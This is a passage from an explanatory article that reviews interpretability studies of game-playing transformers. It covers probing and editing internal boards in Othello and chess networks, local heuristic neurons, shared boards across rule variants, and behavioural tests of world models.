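| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The rise from about 41% to over 90% is less impressive than it looks, because a network that merely stopped moving the deleted piece would also score well. Most other legal moves stay legal when one piece disappears.

Comparing the two boards is more informative. After the edit, the larger network's moves were legal 6.6 percentage points more often on the board without the piece than on the board with it. At least 6.6% of its moves must therefore have been legal only on the board without the piece, for example because another piece moved onto or through the vacated square. Without the edit, such moves made up at most 0.1%, so the edit led the network to treat the square as empty at least some of the time.

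The edit was also less precise than the edits in Othello. In one example, removing the C2 pawn from the network's internal board made the other pawns on that board harder to read.

Karvonen applied the same approach to the players' skill. A linear probe classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy in the larger network, compared with 69.3% in an untrained one. He then computed a "skill vector" by averaging the representations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak players.

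He tested the vector in games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program. From the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the larger network's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%. When the games began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%, possibly because random openings look like the work of weak players and the network predicts weak moves until the vector counteracts this.

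The improvement is better evidence than the decline, because many kinds of damage could make a network play worse, but damage is unlikely to make it win more. Karvonen checked that over 98% of the network's moves stayed legal, but that doesn't rule out damage as the cause of the decline.

### Many local rules

The edits show that the board affects the moves, but not how the network computes the board or the moves. A programmer would write a short procedure that goes through the game move by move, flips the enclosed discs, and then checks each empty square. Othello-GPT can't follow this procedure directly, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It also can't pass the board it has finished computing for one move back to the early layers that process the next move.

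In the interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found signs that the network instead combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is often right, but it ignores who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong. Later layers usually correct these mistakes.

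Lin and colleagues found similar specialisation in how the network computes legal moves from the board. There are 1,036 patterns of discs in a line that can make a move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons (single units in the network) that each detected a group of patterns making the same move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99 across 60,000 positions. Neurons in three of the later layers detected 75.2% of all the patterns this accurately.

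Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability of its move by 15%. Lin and colleagues suggest that these last-layer neurons help to even out the probabilities, since every legal move is equally likely in random games.

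Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree that predicts how active the neuron will be from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position. A path through the tree can be written as a rule, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". In layer 5, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) with an R² above 0.7.

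They then tested whether the neurons did what the rules described. For each square, they switched off all the neurons whose rules matched one pattern that made a move there legal, such as a diagonal. If the rules were right, the move's probability should fall when that pattern made it legal, but not when a different pattern, such as a row, did.

| Effect on the move | All 60 squares: matching pattern | All 60 squares: other pattern | Outer 48 squares: matching pattern | Outer 48 squares: other pattern |
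|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

According to the abstract, the effect is five to ten times as strong for the matching pattern, but that holds only for the outer 48 squares and only on some measures. Over all 60 squares, the effect is about two to four times as strong. In 71% of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability, so the rules leave out much of what the network does. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Jim Maar's work on circuits that carry changes of ownership across many moves. Their method would miss such circuits.

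Local rules are consistent with the editing experiments and even help to explain why edits worked on impossible boards. Changing one disc leaves most small patterns on the board familiar, so rules for those patterns still give the right moves. The success of these edits shows that the network has not simply memorised whole positions, but not that it follows one general procedure.

It is also unclear whether many local rules are an alternative to an algorithm or a way of carrying one out. Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network has only a "bag of independent heuristics", though they could not rule out that it also has a succinct algorithm. Some readers of their post replied that any procedure run in parallel looks like a mass of local checks. An electronic circuit that adds two numbers, for instance, consists of simple logical operations, none of which looks like addition. A better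 sign of an algorithm than how the individual rules look would be a short description that generates all of them, such as one pattern repeated in every position and direction. But the rule about A4 is sometimes wrong, so the rules are not just an exact procedure split into parts.

### One board under several sets of rules

A network that learns two games could keep a separate board for each or use one board for both. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on equal mixtures of ordinary Othello and one of three variants. They then trained linear probes for each game and measured the cosine similarity between the probes' directions.

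| Variant | Difference from Othello | Similarity of directions | Similarity after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | A move flips only the two outermost discs in an enclosed line | about 0.95 | slightly higher |
| DelFlank | Enclosed discs disappear, and the starting position and legal moves also differ | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | The rules are the same, but the names of the squares are scrambled | about 0.03 | 0.98 |

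The last column shows the similarity after the researchers rotated one set of directions to match the other as closely as possible. This rotation can make even unrelated directions look similar, and shuffled directions reached 0.68. The results for DelFlank and Iago are well above that.

Chawla and colleagues then used the directions from one game to edit the board in the other. For both NoMidFlip and DelFlank, this worked almost as well as using the game's own directions. The result suggests that the network has a shared board and applies different rules to it. But it doesn't show that the directions are fully interchangeable. Two directions with a similarity of 0.67 still overlap considerably, and the researchers made a strong edit at all eight layers, so the overlap alone might be enough for the edit to work.

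Sharing a board creates a problem when the same moves lead to different positions in the two games. Suppose a move encloses three discs. Othello flips all three, but NoMidFlip leaves the middle one unchanged. The later moves may be legal in both games for some time, so the network's input could come from either game.

Chawla and colleagues found that the directions for the two games differed most on the squares where the boards were most likely to differ. They also identified a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers that influences which rules the network applies. In ambiguous games, the network gave some probability to moves that were legal under only one set of rules, and 48% of that probability went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. Steering the components towards Othello raised this share to 68%, and steering them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Steering a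 different component in the fifth layer had no effect.

The network trained on Othello and DelFlank behaved differently. After about 12 moves, hardly any random DelFlank game is still legal in Othello, so a game legal in both is almost certainly an Othello game. In such games, the probe for Othello's board was about 99% accurate in layer 5, but the probe for DelFlank's board was only 67% accurate. The network had learned both sets of rules, yet it tracked DelFlank's board poorly when that board was almost useless for predicting the training games. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, so the details might vary with another random start.

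### Testing a network by its continuations

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) examine only which sequences of moves a network allows, ignoring its representations. By their definition, a network recovers the rules of a game if, after any legal start, it allows all legal continuations and no others. A network gives every move some probability, so they count a move as allowed if its probability is above a small threshold.

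They proved that a network meets this definition exactly when it is always right about the next move. But a network can be almost always right about the next move without tracking the position at all. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a network that gives each column the same probability in every position will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

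A smaller version of the game shows how their two tests work. Suppose there are only two columns, left (L) and right (R), each with room for three discs. The position is the number of discs in each column.

The *compression test* uses two games that reach the same position. The moves L, R and the moves R, L both leave one disc in each column, so the same continuations are legal after both. A network that allows L, L after one but not the other fails the test.

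The *distinction test* uses two games that reach different positions:

| Continuation | After R, R | After L, L |
|---|---|---|
| L | Legal | Legal |
| L, L | Legal | Illegal |
| L, R, L | Legal | Illegal |
| R, L, L | Legal | Illegal |

The next move alone can't distinguish these positions, because both columns are open in each. The last three rows of the table are the shortest continuations that are legal after R, R but not after L, L. Recall is the share of these that the network allows only after R, R. Precision is the share of correct distinctions among all those the network makes between the two positions. A network that always gives both columns the same probability passes the compression test, because it treats all positions alike, but its recall in the distinction test is zero.

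In 2025, Vafa and other researchers proposed a further test, which fine-tunes a network on a small amount of data and examines how it extrapolates. In the toy game, researchers could teach the network a new label for the position after L, R and then check which label it gives after R, L. A network organised around the position should give the same label. A network organised around the latest move might not, and one that tracks only which columns are open might also give that label to L, L. Editing an existing board can't show how the network would extrapolate, because editing tests how the network uses the board for the task it was originally trained on.

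Vafa and colleagues applied their 2024 tests most fully to taxi routes in Manhattan. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through a network of 4,580 intersections. Nearly all the predicted turns were possible, and the representations appeared to encode the taxi's location. Yet the transformers did badly on the tests, and the street map the researchers reconstructed from their outputs contained streets that could not exist. When the researchers forced detours, the transformers could no longer find routes reliably.

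They likewise report that Othello networks can do very well on some tasks while being far from recovering the game's rules, but this may not be true of every Othello network. The network that Li and colleagues trained on human games clearly doesn't meet the definition, since its top prediction was illegal about one time in 20. It may also fail the tests for a reason unrelated to the board, because good players avoid bad moves and a network that predicts their games may give a legal but terrible move a probability below the threshold. Neither problem applies to the network trained on random games, whose top prediction was illegal only about once in 10,000 times.

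Yuan and Søgaard also had their fully trained models predict two moves in a row. The models erred in 2.8% to 6.2% of cases, compared with less than 0.1% for a single move. They see this as a sign that planning ahead is difficult. But a model that adds its first move to the game and then predicts again should err less than about 0.2% of the time. The higher error rate may therefore have more to do with how the models produced the two moves than with what they had learned about the board.

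### How a usable board can still fail

A network can fail Vafa and colleagues' tests even if it has a board that probes can read and edits can change. A board that is right on 99.6% of squares has about one wrong square in every four positions. The wrong disc affects only moves whose lines pass through it, so the next move will usually still be legal. The mistake is more likely to matter over a long continuation. The editing experiments would rarely reveal it, because they check only the next move.

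Local rules could cause failures in the compression test in particular. The rule about A4 depends on which move came last. If two games reach the same board by playing moves in a different order, the rule may apply in only one of them, so the network may make different mistakes about the same position.

### What each side means by "world model"

Li and colleagues use "world model" to mean an understandable model of the process that produces the sequences. Their evidence is that the network has a representation of the board that a probe can read and that affects the predicted moves. Chawla and colleagues define the term as "an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the latent state" of that process, which in Othello is the board. They distinguish this from a model that predicts how the state will change, the usual meaning in reinforcement learning.

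Taken literally, their definition is too easy to meet, because any network that preserves the list of moves would meet it. To exclude such a network, the definition must also limit how much computation reconstructing the board may use, as a linear probe does, or require the network to use the result.

Vafa and colleagues' definition is stricter in that a network fails if it gives even one illegal continuation a probability above the threshold, though their precision and recall scores also show how close it comes. But the definition is also looser, because it doesn't require a board inside the network. An enormous table listing every legal continuation of every game would pass, although it contains no board that a probe could read or an edit could change. Vafa and colleagues have a practical reason for judging only behaviour, since someone who wants to use a network for navigation needs it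 to cope with detours, whatever its representations look like.

Yuan and Søgaard instead want a world model to include the layout of the board, such as which squares are neighbours. Lin and colleagues ask whether the network computes the board by a short general procedure or by many separate rules. A network could satisfy any of these requirements without satisfying all the others.

Combining the methods would show where a failure comes from. Suppose two games reach the same Othello position, but the network allows different continuations. If a probe reads different boards in the two games, the network has probably tracked the discs incorrectly. If the probe reads the same correct board in both, the mistake is more likely in how the network gets from the board to its moves.
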